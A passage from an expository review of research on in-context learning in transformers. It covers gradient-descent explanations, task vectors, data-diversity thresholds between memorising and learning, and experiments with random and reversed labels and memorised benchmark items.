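The regression networks above were trained only on synthetic problems, many of them on the same kind of problem they were later tested on, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent from the claim that a language model's weights do so. Most of the evidence supports only the first claim.

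Dai and colleagues (2023) had made the second claim. They rewrote attention so that the contribution of the examples looks like an update to a weight matrix, and argued that a language model in effect fine-tunes itself on its prompt, where fine-tuning means further training of an existing model. Like the equivalence that Dherin and colleagues proved, this algebra alone is not evidence of learning, so the argument depends on the experiments by Dai and colleagues. They compared the changes that examples in the prompt cause inside a model with those caused by fine-tuning on the same examples, and found that the two were more alike than expected by chance.

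In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with the same kind of model, which has 1.3 billion weights. They found that one measure rescaled the activations before subtracting them, which can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. They corrected this flaw and added an untrained model as a control, which the original work lacked. The table gives the corrected similarity between the two kinds of change in the attention layers' outputs, where 1 means the same direction.

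| Task | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST5) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The untrained model can't learn from its context, but it scored at least as high as the trained model on four of the five tasks. On a second measure, which compared where the models attended, the trained model scored clearly higher on two tasks.

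The order in which layers compute gives another reason to doubt the claim. In fine-tuning, the update to an early layer depends on gradients that pass back through all the later ones, but when a model reads a prompt, an early layer has no access to what later layers will compute. Deutch and colleagues tried a form of gradient descent that respects this limit, and the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. Their criticism of the idea that a model fine-tunes itself does not affect the regression networks, where gradient descent acts on a small linear model inside the activations.

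Shen and colleagues tested both ideas on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They fine-tuned either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, and compared the results with in-context learning from the same examples. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and in-context learning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. In-context learning was also usually more accurate. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

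They also point out that batch gradient descent ignores the order of examples, while in-context learning does not. In their tests, the model was more sensitive to order than versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. This sensitivity rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent. It is weaker evidence against a stack of attention layers that each take a gradient descent step, because each position in a language model can use only earlier positions, so order can affect the intermediate results.

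Another of their arguments is weaker. They point out that the published construction for linear attention would require more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices to be zero, but far fewer are close to zero. However, the construction fixes only the products of certain matrices, and matrices with far fewer zeros can have the same products.

Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the model that might contain a small internal learner, and they leave the question open. The gradient-descent account therefore has strong support in small regression networks, but there is very little evidence that it describes how language models learn from prompts.

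### Task vectors

A different finding comes from large language models, which may form a compact code for a task in their activations, called a task vector or function vector. For example, if a prompt contains the pairs "hot → cold" and "tall → short" and ends with "fast →", the model may form a code for "give the opposite". To find this vector, researchers copy activations from this prompt into a run on another prompt that shows a different task. If the model then answers a new word with its opposite, the copied activations carry the task. This technique, called patching, is a causal intervention.

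Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) identified task vectors in language models. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) reports that these vectors appear consistently in the middle layers of models with billions of weights, across different model families. A task vector shows that the model has condensed its examples into a representation that steers later layers. It doesn't show how the model computed the vector, or whether the vector selects a task stored in the weights or describes a new rule.

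In Raj and Reddy's theory, each layer adds some information about the task to the vector, and the feed-forward parts use what the vector already contains to determine what to extract from the examples next. Each extraction therefore depends on the earlier ones, whereas a network with a single layer has to extract everything at once.

Taking measurements in sequence helps only if earlier results change which measurement is best to take next. When regression coefficients are normally distributed, they do not, because the uncertainty left after a measurement is the same whatever its result. The theory therefore predicts that a deep network will do no better than a single layer that can extract the same total information. Raj and Reddy contrasted this with coefficients arranged in a tree. The sign of the first coefficient determines which of two others is nonzero, the sign of that one determines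 the next, and so on for eight levels. A deep network can follow the path and measure one relevant coefficient at a time. A single layer can measure combinations of all the coefficients on a level, but noise from the irrelevant ones makes the relevant sign harder to detect.

Small trained transformers with linear attention behaved as predicted. Depth gave no advantage on the bell-curve tasks. On the tree tasks, the eight-layer network beat the best single-layer strategy the researchers could find, but was less accurate than their step-by-step strategy.

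They then tested the mechanism by patching. While the network worked on one task, they replaced its keys, which determine what each layer extracts, with keys from another task. The error was large if the two tasks took different branches near the top of the tree and the replacement began in an early layer, but small if the tasks shared most of their path or the replacement began late. This is expected if early results determine what later layers extract. The same experiment worked in a more conventional linear-attention transformer, and depth also helped networks with softmax attention. It is unknown whether language models build their task vectors this way, but Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that using such vectors requires attention and feed-forward parts to interact over several layers.

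## When does a network learn to learn instead of memorising tasks?

A task vector might select a task stored in the weights or describe one that is new to the network. The training data, especially the number of different tasks in it, largely determines which of these a network learns to do. A network can easily store a few tasks. As the number grows, storing them takes longer or becomes impossible, and a procedure that works for any task may reduce the loss sooner.

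### Thousands of tasks from one set of pictures

Kirsch and colleagues needed far more tasks than existing datasets provide, so they made their own from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task they drew a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels, then changed every picture x and label y:

(x, y) → (Ax, ρ(y))

Multiplying by A makes each new pixel a random mixture of all the old ones. The result looks like noise to a person, but two 7s usually remain more alike than a 7 and a 1, so a learner can still classify them. The reordering of the labels determines which label the 7s get, such as 2 or 9.

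The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier, which labels a single picture without seeing any examples. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, as expected if it stored each task in its weights. They then trained transformers on sequences of 100 pictures from a single task, giving each correct label one step after its picture. A large enough transformer could fit a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including tasks absent from training, but this took at least 8,192 training tasks.

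To find out what had changed, they measured how much accuracy rose between the first and last prediction in a sequence. With few training tasks, it didn't rise, which indicates task memorisation. With more, it rose only on the training tasks, which indicates task identification. With thousands of tasks, it also rose on digits jumbled in new ways and on jumbled clothing images from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST.

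Near the boundary between memorising and general learning, the outcome depended on chance. The researchers trained a smaller transformer with 32 random seeds for each number of tasks. Starting at about 6,000 tasks, some runs produced a general learner and others a memoriser, with almost none in between. With many more tasks, every run produced a general learner.

### How far the learned procedure carries over

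The table gives the accuracy on the 100th picture after 99 labelled examples, where guessing would score 10%. The networks had trained only on tasks made from MNIST. VSML is a recurrent design that reuses the same weights across its inputs and outputs, which builds in some of the generality that the transformer has to learn.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
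|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |
| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |

The transformer's score on clothes is strong evidence of task learning, since its weights held nothing about clothes. Its lead over gradient descent is less impressive than it looks, because gradient descent made only one update per example, while people usually go through the data many times.

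The transformer's accuracy on photographs was much closer to chance than to competent performance. The raw pixels seem to be part of the problem. When a network already trained on a large photograph collection first converted every picture into features, the transformer reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR10 after 100 examples, although its own training tasks still came from MNIST.

The transformer also scored 100% on sets of ten random images with random labels. This shows only that it can remember, because each image comes up about ten times in a sequence of 100.

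### Memory size and a long plateau

Kirsch and colleagues attribute the LSTM's low scores to its small memory. Its hidden state had 256 numbers, whereas a transformer with their default settings holds about 200,000 in its keys and values after 100 examples. When they varied the memory of several architectures, those with similar amounts performed about equally well, even with very different numbers of weights. LSTMs with larger hidden states were also harder to train, so lack of memory may not fully explain the low scores.

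General learning took a long time to appear. In a run with 65,536 tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the network memorised small biases in the training data, and its loss on new tasks rose.

Larger batches of tasks shortened the plateau, although the network had to process more tasks in total before leaving it. A small change to the optimiser more than halved the plateau's length. The most effective change was to make part of the training easier by always giving the digits the same labels in a fraction of each batch. This removed the plateau, and the network moved smoothly from memorising to learning. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language also contains easy subtasks that help in this way.

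Adding tasks made the plateau longer. When training ended after 50,000 steps, some networks trained on very many tasks were still on the plateau, while networks trained on fewer had become general learners. More variety therefore helps only if training lasts long enough for the network to get past the plateau.

### Better on new tasks because training missed the optimum

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression because they could calculate the optimal predictor, which nobody knows for jumbled pictures. Each task was a list of eight coefficients, and each sequence gave up to 16 noisy examples. The researchers drew a fixed number of lists before training and trained the network only on those.

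They compared the transformer with two predictors. One is the best possible on the training tasks. It stores every training list wᵢ and averages them with the weights

pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Like the predictor that knew only two coins, it identifies tasks. The other is ridge regression, which assumes that the coefficients can take any values from a normal distribution and is the best possible on new tasks.

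Suppose a task has a single coefficient, the stored values are 1 and 3, and σ² = 0.25. Every example has the input 1 and the output 2.2. After one example, the identifying predictor estimates 2.66 and ridge regression estimates 1.76. After ten, the identifying predictor estimates 3.00, while ridge regression estimates 2.15, close to the correct 2.2.

Up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the identifying predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number grew, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then trained on more sequences from each of the same tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks, this eventually tied the network more closely to its training tasks, as one would expect, but with 32,768 or more it brought the network closer to ridge regression.

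The identifying predictor still had the lowest possible training loss, so training had not reached the Bayesian optimum. The transformer did worse than the identifying predictor on its training tasks but much better on new ones.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was only remembering its tasks imprecisely. They compared it with a predictor that blurs each stored list into a range of similar lists, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better.

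The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with eight coefficients to about 65,000 with 32. The number of coefficient lists needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the network was not succeeding by storing a list close to every new one. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Making a small transformer deeper or wider raised the threshold, which suggests that networks with more room to memorise need more varied data before they generalise.

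### Clustered, rare and ambiguous items

In these experiments the rule usually changed from one sequence to the next. But in ordinary text most words keep their meanings, so a model could learn those meanings once and ignore the context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated which properties of the data lead a transformer to use the context anyway.

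The data came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a character to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could memorise it. It could also copy the label whenever the same character appeared earlier in the sequence. To test for copying, the researchers showed new characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. To test for memory, they asked the transformer to classify a familiar character that did not appear in the context.

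In-context learning became stronger when characters came in clusters, as names and technical terms do in a text. Chan and colleagues call such data bursty. It also became stronger when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, and when a character could have different labels in different sequences. Using many drawings of each character instead of a single image also helped, because it hampered memorising more than copying. All these changes weakened in-weights learning.

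The two kinds of learning could exist together if some characters were much more common than others. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the item with rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, so with α = 1 the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one. Transformers trained on such data memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from the context. With no skew they learned only in context, and with a strong skew they lost the ability to do so. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent of about 1, which may help explain why language models can do both.

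Recurrent networks with the same depth, width and number of weights as the transformer never beat chance on new characters. The function-fitting experiments showed that LSTMs can learn in context when nearly every sequence poses a new task, so their failure here depends on the data. Chan and colleagues also gave the recurrent networks less memory than the transformer, and the results of Kirsch and colleagues suggest that memory matters more than the number of weights.

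### People change strategy too

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, tested 530 people on a similar task. A screen showed seven pictures and seven digits alternating in a ring, with one of the pictures repeated in the centre. The correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from the matching picture. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they could use feedback during training to work it out or to memorise the digit for each picture.

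Participants who had seen all the pictures equally often scored 85.7% with new pictures and 7.3% when only memory could help, where guessing gives 10%. Those who trained on very skewed data (α = 4) scored 17.0% with new pictures and 97.4% when only memory could help. Small transformers showed the same reversal, and the switch happened near α = 1 for both people and transformers.

In this study, hardly any people or transformers mastered both strategies at α = 1, although the larger transformers in Chan and colleagues' experiments did. The best exponent therefore depends on the network and the task. When the researchers drew half of the central pictures from a uniform distribution and half from a skewed one, 34% of people and 62% of transformers became good at both strategies.

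The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied pictures first did better with new pictures than people who saw the varied ones last, and they remembered the familiar pictures equally well. Transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned first.

In another experiment, participants had to move a pointer to uncover parts of the screen. Those trained on varied pictures usually uncovered the matching picture and then the digit three steps later. The transformer used an induction head, which links every picture to its digit and then searches for the match. The two procedures are similar, but people have a lifetime of practice at finding rules, while the transformers started from random weights. The results support the idea that the same data favour the same strategy more strongly than the idea that brains and transformers share a mechanism.

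### In-context learning can disappear

Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of training for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, and found that in-context learning peaked and then faded. The training loss kept falling, so it did not reveal the decline. The decline is surprising because the network could solve every training sequence by copying the answer from the context.

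Making the networks deeper did not make the ability last longer. Increasing the number of characters raised the peak and slowed the decline, and a moderate skew delayed both the peak and the decline. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline altogether. The decline matters to developers who train small models for a very long time so that they cost less to run, because these developers usually assume an ability will last once it appears.

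Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In one test, they swapped two labels that had been fixed during training. For example, if character X had always been labelled 24 and Y 25, the context paired X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network then had to label X. As training went on, the network switched from answering 25, which follows the context, to answering 24, which relies on its weights.

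The new strategy was a hybrid of in-weights and in-context learning. The weights stored which label belongs to each character, and the network found that label in the context and copied it. When the correct label was missing from the context, the network did barely better than chance, so the strategy did not use memory alone.

The old and new strategies also used the same second-layer heads to copy labels. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the network's behaviour barely changed, except at the very beginning of training. The change took place in the first layer, where the heads switched from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position.

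Singh and his co-authors conclude that the two strategies help each other as well as compete. The hybrid develops slowly, but it helps build the copying heads that in-context learning needs to appear quickly. They then changed the data so that the context contained the same image as the query, rather than another drawing of the same character. This removed the hybrid's long-run advantage, and in-context learning persisted.

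### A race to reduce the loss

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) argues that the switch from memorising to learning in context can depend more on how fast the network learns each approach than on whether it runs out of room to memorise tasks. The paper's transformer had one attention layer and learned labels for a fixed set of random items. Each context held 100 labelled items, including a copy of the query. The network memorised when the set was small and learned in context when the set contained more than about 10,000 items.

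In their model of this network, the feed-forward part memorises labels, the attention part copies them from the context, and the network adds the two scores. Let c be the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label, and N the number of items in the context. Early in training, the attention part learns at a rate proportional to

c / N

At first c is about 0.5. If memorising reduces it to 0.05, the attention part learns ten times more slowly because it has little error left to correct. If c falls to zero soon enough, in-context learning never develops.

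This can show whether memorisation is limited by speed or by capacity. If the memorising part can't store the whole set, c never reaches zero, and in-context learning always appears in the end. Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorising part alone on sets of 500 to 50,000 items and added up c over training. The total was finite for every set, so the network could store all the items even above the threshold, and it learned in context because memorising them took too long.

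The total grew as the number of items to the power of 0.7. According to the theory, the threshold should therefore grow as the context length to the power of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The researchers measured an exponent of 1.41 in the original transformer, so doubling the context length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. The theory also explains why runs near the threshold split into two groups. The time the attention part needs depends exponentially on its random starting weights, so a small difference in those weights can determine which group a run falls into.

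### Four phases and two thresholds

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) combines the explanations based on speed and capacity. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten possible items and its own fixed transition probabilities. They found four strategies and traced a circuit for each by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed.

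| Strategy | Information from the context | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| General, single items | How often each item has appeared | The first attention layer averages the context, and the first feed-forward part turns the average into a prediction |
| General, pairs | Which items have followed the current one | An induction head spread over both layers |
| Memorising, single items | Item frequencies, which identify a stored chain | Both feed-forward parts combine the average with the current item and retrieve the stored probabilities |
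| Memorising, pairs | Pairs of neighbouring items, which identify a stored chain | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes into a task vector, and the second feed-forward part decodes it |

Every network began by predicting from single-item frequencies. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised them. Those trained on more suddenly formed an induction head and could predict sequences from chains that were not in their training data. With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, further training eventually replaced this general strategy with memorisation. The researchers estimate that the general strategy is permanent above 7,000 chains.

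Between the two thresholds, the network eventually memorises the possible chains because this gives a lower training loss. It can then identify the right chain from a short context, whereas a general learner has to estimate all the transition probabilities from the sequence.

The threshold of 94 chains depends on whether the network forms an induction head before it memorises the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising slows down as their number grows. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. When they slowed down only the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. A shortage of storage can't explain the doubling, because slowing the induction circuit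 didn't change the network's architecture.

The threshold near 7,000 seems to come from limits on what the network can store and retrieve. Networks generalised for a time proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)² before they switched to memorising, so halving the distance to the threshold made this phase last four times as long. The threshold is an extrapolation, because no experiment can rule out a switch after more training. An independent estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, gave about 5,000.

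To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified version of the circuit that memorises pairs. Removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the task vector lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that encodes the pairs had almost no effect. Enlarging the task vector raised the threshold. The main difficulty is therefore turning a task vector into the right probabilities.

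The researchers confirmed the role of task vectors by patching. When they replaced one chain's vector with another's, the network predicted according to the second chain. But a task vector doesn't prove that a network is memorising. With very many chains and a large enough vector, the same type of circuit learned to predict new chains almost optimally, without an induction head.

### Why the change can be sudden

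Improving one layer of an induction head has little effect until the other has improved too. Small regularities in the data can help a network get past this stage. In Gibson and colleagues' chains, the item before the current one is slightly more likely than average to come next. This pushes the first layer to attend to the previous item, which is what an induction head needs. When the researchers removed the regularity, the first layer developed this attention more slowly at first.

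Nguyen and Reddy found a similar effect. In their contexts, the more common label was slightly more likely to be correct. When they used equal numbers of both labels, many runs failed to learn in context, and the threshold was much higher. Kirsch and colleagues' remedy for the plateau also gave the network an easy pattern to start with.

Softmax attention also contributes to the suddenness. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed how a single layer learns to copy the previous item, the first step of an induction head. The copying pattern appeared abruptly with softmax, at about 300 training sequences, but developed gradually with linear attention. Experiments on linear attention may therefore miss the sudden changes that occur in ordinary transformers.

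### Where the explanations conflict

The dispute over speed and capacity is partly about different thresholds. Raventós and colleagues saw a smaller transformer's predictions move towards ridge regression and then back towards the identifying predictor when there were fewer tasks than the threshold. Above the threshold, the predictions did not move back, even after four times as much training. This resembles Gibson and colleagues' threshold near 7,000, where generalisation becomes permanent. The way runs split in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments looks more like a race. Slowing one circuit and measuring the threshold again, as Gibson and colleagues did, would test this in both settings.

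Explanations of why in-context learning fades are harder to reconcile. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, it disappears because a penalty on large weights shrinks the attention part once slow memorising has made that part unnecessary, and it lasts if the penalty is removed. But in Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, such a penalty preserved in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy applied their penalty more heavily to the attention part, and they suggest that penalising a whole network affects its circuits in ways that are hard to separate. Penalising attention and feed-forward weights separately in the larger transformers would test their explanation.

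Nguyen and Reddy also treat the memorising and copying circuits as largely independent, whereas Singh and colleagues' layer-swapping experiment shows that both strategies can use the same heads. Both may be right about their own networks, because a one-layer transformer can memorise in its feed-forward part, while a transformer made only of attention layers has to use attention for both memorising and copying.

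*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice of strategy as a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity during training, without referring to circuits. Memorising predicts the training tasks more accurately than the general strategy, but it is more complex because it has to specify every task. Suppose memorising saves 0.01 bits per item but takes 10,000 more bits to specify. In a simple version of this tradeoff, the general strategy is better for the first million items and memorising is better after that. This would explain why generalisation can appear first and then fade, and why it lasts longer when there are more tasks to specify. The framework predicts a transformer's behaviour throughout training without access to its weights.

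A trade-off between accuracy and complexity favours one strategy for a given dataset, so it does not by itself explain why runs that differ only in random seed can end up with different strategies. Gibson and colleagues' experiment with the slowed circuit is a more direct test of this account. The threshold doubled even though the strategies remained as accurate and as complex as before. One could count a strategy as more complex if gradient descent takes longer to find it, but the theory would then have to include the race between strategies. The accuracy-complexity account may still be the better tool for predicting what a network will do when nobody has traced its circuits.

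## Do language models learn new tasks from a prompt or recognise old ones?

Gibson and colleagues could tell memorising from general learning because they had generated every Markov chain in the training data. Nobody can list all the tasks in a large language model's training text. When such a model solves a problem after a few examples, it may have learned the task from the prompt, or the prompt may have brought out an ability that training had already stored in the weights.

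The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), left this question open. It used "meta-learning" for the combination of slow training and fast adaptation, and defined the term in a footnote to cover both learning a task from scratch and recognising a pattern from training. In its discussion of limitations, the paper described a spectrum. At one end, the model has trained on examples just like those in the prompt. Further along, it recognises a familiar task in a new format, and at the far end it learns an entirely new skill. The paper suggested that GPT-3's position on the spectrum could vary by task. The model seemed likely to learn to unscramble letters and use invented words from scratch, but its ability to translate must have come from training.

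### Inferring the type of document

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the recognition view a mathematical form. A model that predicts the next word has to infer what type of document it is reading. Short biographies, for instance, usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model can infer the biography pattern and continue with "Polish". The fact that Curie was Polish comes from the weights. This is the mixture of tasks from the coin example, with document types in place of coins.

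Real documents don't look like prompts, however. After "German", a biography continues with Einstein's occupation, so a jump to Gandhi is improbable in any type of document. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works if the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the jumps. Suppose each example multiplies the odds of the right document type by 8, and each jump divides them by at most 4. The odds then at least double with every example, so ten examples multiply them by at least 1,024. Longer examples help because they contain more words that fit the right type, and some of this evidence comes from the inputs alone.

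To test the theory, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial documents of five types, using a different hidden Markov model for each type. Transformers and LSTMs trained on these documents became more accurate as the number and length of the examples in the prompt increased. When the training documents were all of one type, more examples did not help. The experiments also reproduced two oddities of GPT-3. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and in some settings a few examples gave worse results than none.

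The transformer was trained on five types of document and could not learn from prompts based on five new types. A network that only identifies tasks would fail in this way, but the failure may also be due to the small number of training types. Raventós and colleagues found that their transformers generalised to new regression tasks only after training on thousands of tasks, so this failure is weak evidence about models trained on web text.

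The theorem of Xie and colleagues applies as the number of examples goes to infinity. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, showed that a limited number is enough. They assumed that the training text is a mixture of clearly different tasks, none too rare, and that neighbouring paragraphs are nearly independent. Under these assumptions, the probability of the prompt under a wrong task shrinks exponentially, relative to its probability under the right one, as examples accumulate.

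Their proof still works if someone randomly flips the labels in the prompt, because the inputs alone can identify the task. It does not cover tasks missing from the training mixture, which the researchers leave as an open question. Both theorems show that recognition can produce in-context learning, but they cannot show that language models do nothing else, because both assume that the task was in the training data.

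### Examples with random labels

If a model recognises a task from the inputs and the layout, wrong labels in the prompt should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using six language models that ranged from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in each prompt. They compared prompts with correctly labelled examples to prompts where they drew each label at random from the possible answers, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative".

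Random labels lowered most scores by no more than five percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Examples with random labels usually still gave better results than no examples. The researchers then changed other parts of the examples to find out what the models were using.

| Change to the examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the correct set of answers | 0 to 5 points lower |
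| Inputs replaced with sentences from unrelated text | 3 to 16 points lower in most tests |
| Labels replaced with random English words | 5 to 16 points lower when the model had to generate the label |
| Only inputs or only labels, without pairs | About as bad as having no examples, or worse |

The models had apparently learned from the examples what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned new tasks if learning means acquiring the rule that connects inputs with labels, but that they had in a broader sense that includes adapting to the inputs, answers and format.

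The experiment applies the shuffled-label control to language models and shows that they often don't need correct labels. But random labels can't show that a model is unable to learn from labels, because a model that does learn from them can still look like a pure recogniser in this test. For example, a Bayesian predictor might start with odds of 19 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the opposite one, and expect 90% of labels to follow the true rule. Each label that fits the usual meaning multiplies the odds by 9, and each label that doesn't fit divides them by 9. With 16 random labels, about eight fit and eight don't, so the odds stay near 19 to 1 and the predictor answers as before. If all 16 labels are reversed, the odds become roughly 100 trillion to 1 in favour of the opposite meaning.

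Some effects were also much larger than the averages. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels reduced one model's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and cite later work by Kim and colleagues (2022), who found that reversed labels substantially lowered classification scores.

### Reversed and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, mainly tested models with reversed labels. They gave models from five families 16 examples of each class, with every "positive" changed to "negative" and vice versa, but scored the answers against the original labels. A model that follows the examples should therefore score well below 50%.

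When the labels were reversed, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and to as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models. Small models barely changed their answers, which agrees with the random-label results.

In a second test, the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to rely on how inputs and labels were paired instead of what the labels meant. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, and the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

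These results showed that the weak effect of random labels in the earlier work did not mean that language models in general ignore the pairing. Pan and colleagues (2023) also separated task recognition from task learning, and found that recognition appears in smaller models while learning improves with scale.

Size is only part of the explanation. The largest GPT-3 model has about 175 billion weights, but its accuracy fell only to chance when the labels were reversed. Wei and colleagues classed it as a small model for this reason, which makes their claim about large models partly true by definition. The three PaLM models are better evidence for the claim because they differ only in size.

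Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, did better than PaLM with meaningless labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model. Yet with reversed labels, it never scored below chance. Instruction training had strengthened its use of labels' ordinary meanings more than its ability to learn new ones. A model that is good at learning from examples can therefore still fail the reversed-label test because it keeps using the labels' ordinary meanings.

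*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested reversed labels on more models, including the LLaMA and Falcon families. When a model had beaten chance with normal labels, reversing them usually made its results significantly worse. The paper measured both accuracy and the probabilities that models gave to the labels. The probabilities can reveal an influence that accuracy misses, because a model may give its answer a lower probability without changing the answer.

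### How much of the task is new?

A model that follows reversed labels has learned something from the prompt, but perhaps not much. If it can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, it only has to learn which label goes with which group. With two labels, that is one bit of information. The model is therefore recognising a distinction it learned in training and learning the labelling from the context. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might handle some unseen tasks in a similar way, by combining familiar content with general operations such as copying or reordering.

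Models can rely less on what they learned in training when the task uses numbers. Wei and colleagues asked models to sort lists of numbers into two classes with meaningless labels, where the boundary between the classes depended on a weighted sum of the numbers. The largest models could do this to some extent. A model may have learned in training that such boundaries exist, but it has to work out the position of this one from the examples in the prompt.

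*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) gave GPT-3 examples of a simple linear function and asked it to predict further values. GPT-3 did at least as well as Bayesian linear regression with a standard prior. When the researchers put several such tasks one after another in a single prompt, GPT-3 did better on the last than on the first. They attribute the gain to the earlier tasks changing GPT-3's prior about what kind of function to expect.

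This is learning to learn in Thrun and Pratt's sense, and it happens entirely in the activations. The learning still stays within a familiar family of functions, since web text contains many linear relationships. Garg and colleagues' regression networks similarly learned new coefficients for a type of function that appeared throughout their training.

### Memorised test questions

Another weakness of experiments on published datasets is that the model may have been trained on the test questions. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) measured how much memorised text a prompt can bring out. They split items from public datasets into two parts, gave GPT-4 the first part, and asked it to write the second. They counted an exact or nearly exact match as memorised.

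Without examples, GPT-4 reproduced between 11% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 other items from the same dataset in the prompt, the range rose to 18–63.5%, and with 100 or 200 it rose to 24–75%. Most of the increase came from the text of the examples, and little came from their labels. Where examples improved GPT-4's performance on the datasets' actual tasks, the improvement correlated strongly with the amount of memorised text, and GPT-4 did better on the items it could reproduce.

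Part of this measured memory may be pattern learning. In WNLI, the dataset with the highest figure, each item has two sentences, and the second often restates the end of the first with a pronoun replaced. One item begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" and continues "Pete is very successful". A model that learned this pattern from 200 examples could sometimes write the second sentence without having stored it. Items in TREC, a collection of questions, are harder to guess, but GPT-4 still reproduced about 40% of them. For example, it completed "How many cubic feet of space does a" with "gallon of water occupy?"

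The correlation doesn't establish a cause either, because better examples could improve both recall and performance. Golchin and colleagues also deliberately chose datasets that GPT-4 had trained on. The experiment still shows that accuracy on a well-known benchmark is poor evidence of task learning, because examples that demonstrate a task can also help the model recall the benchmark's answers.

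### Patterns that no model has memorised

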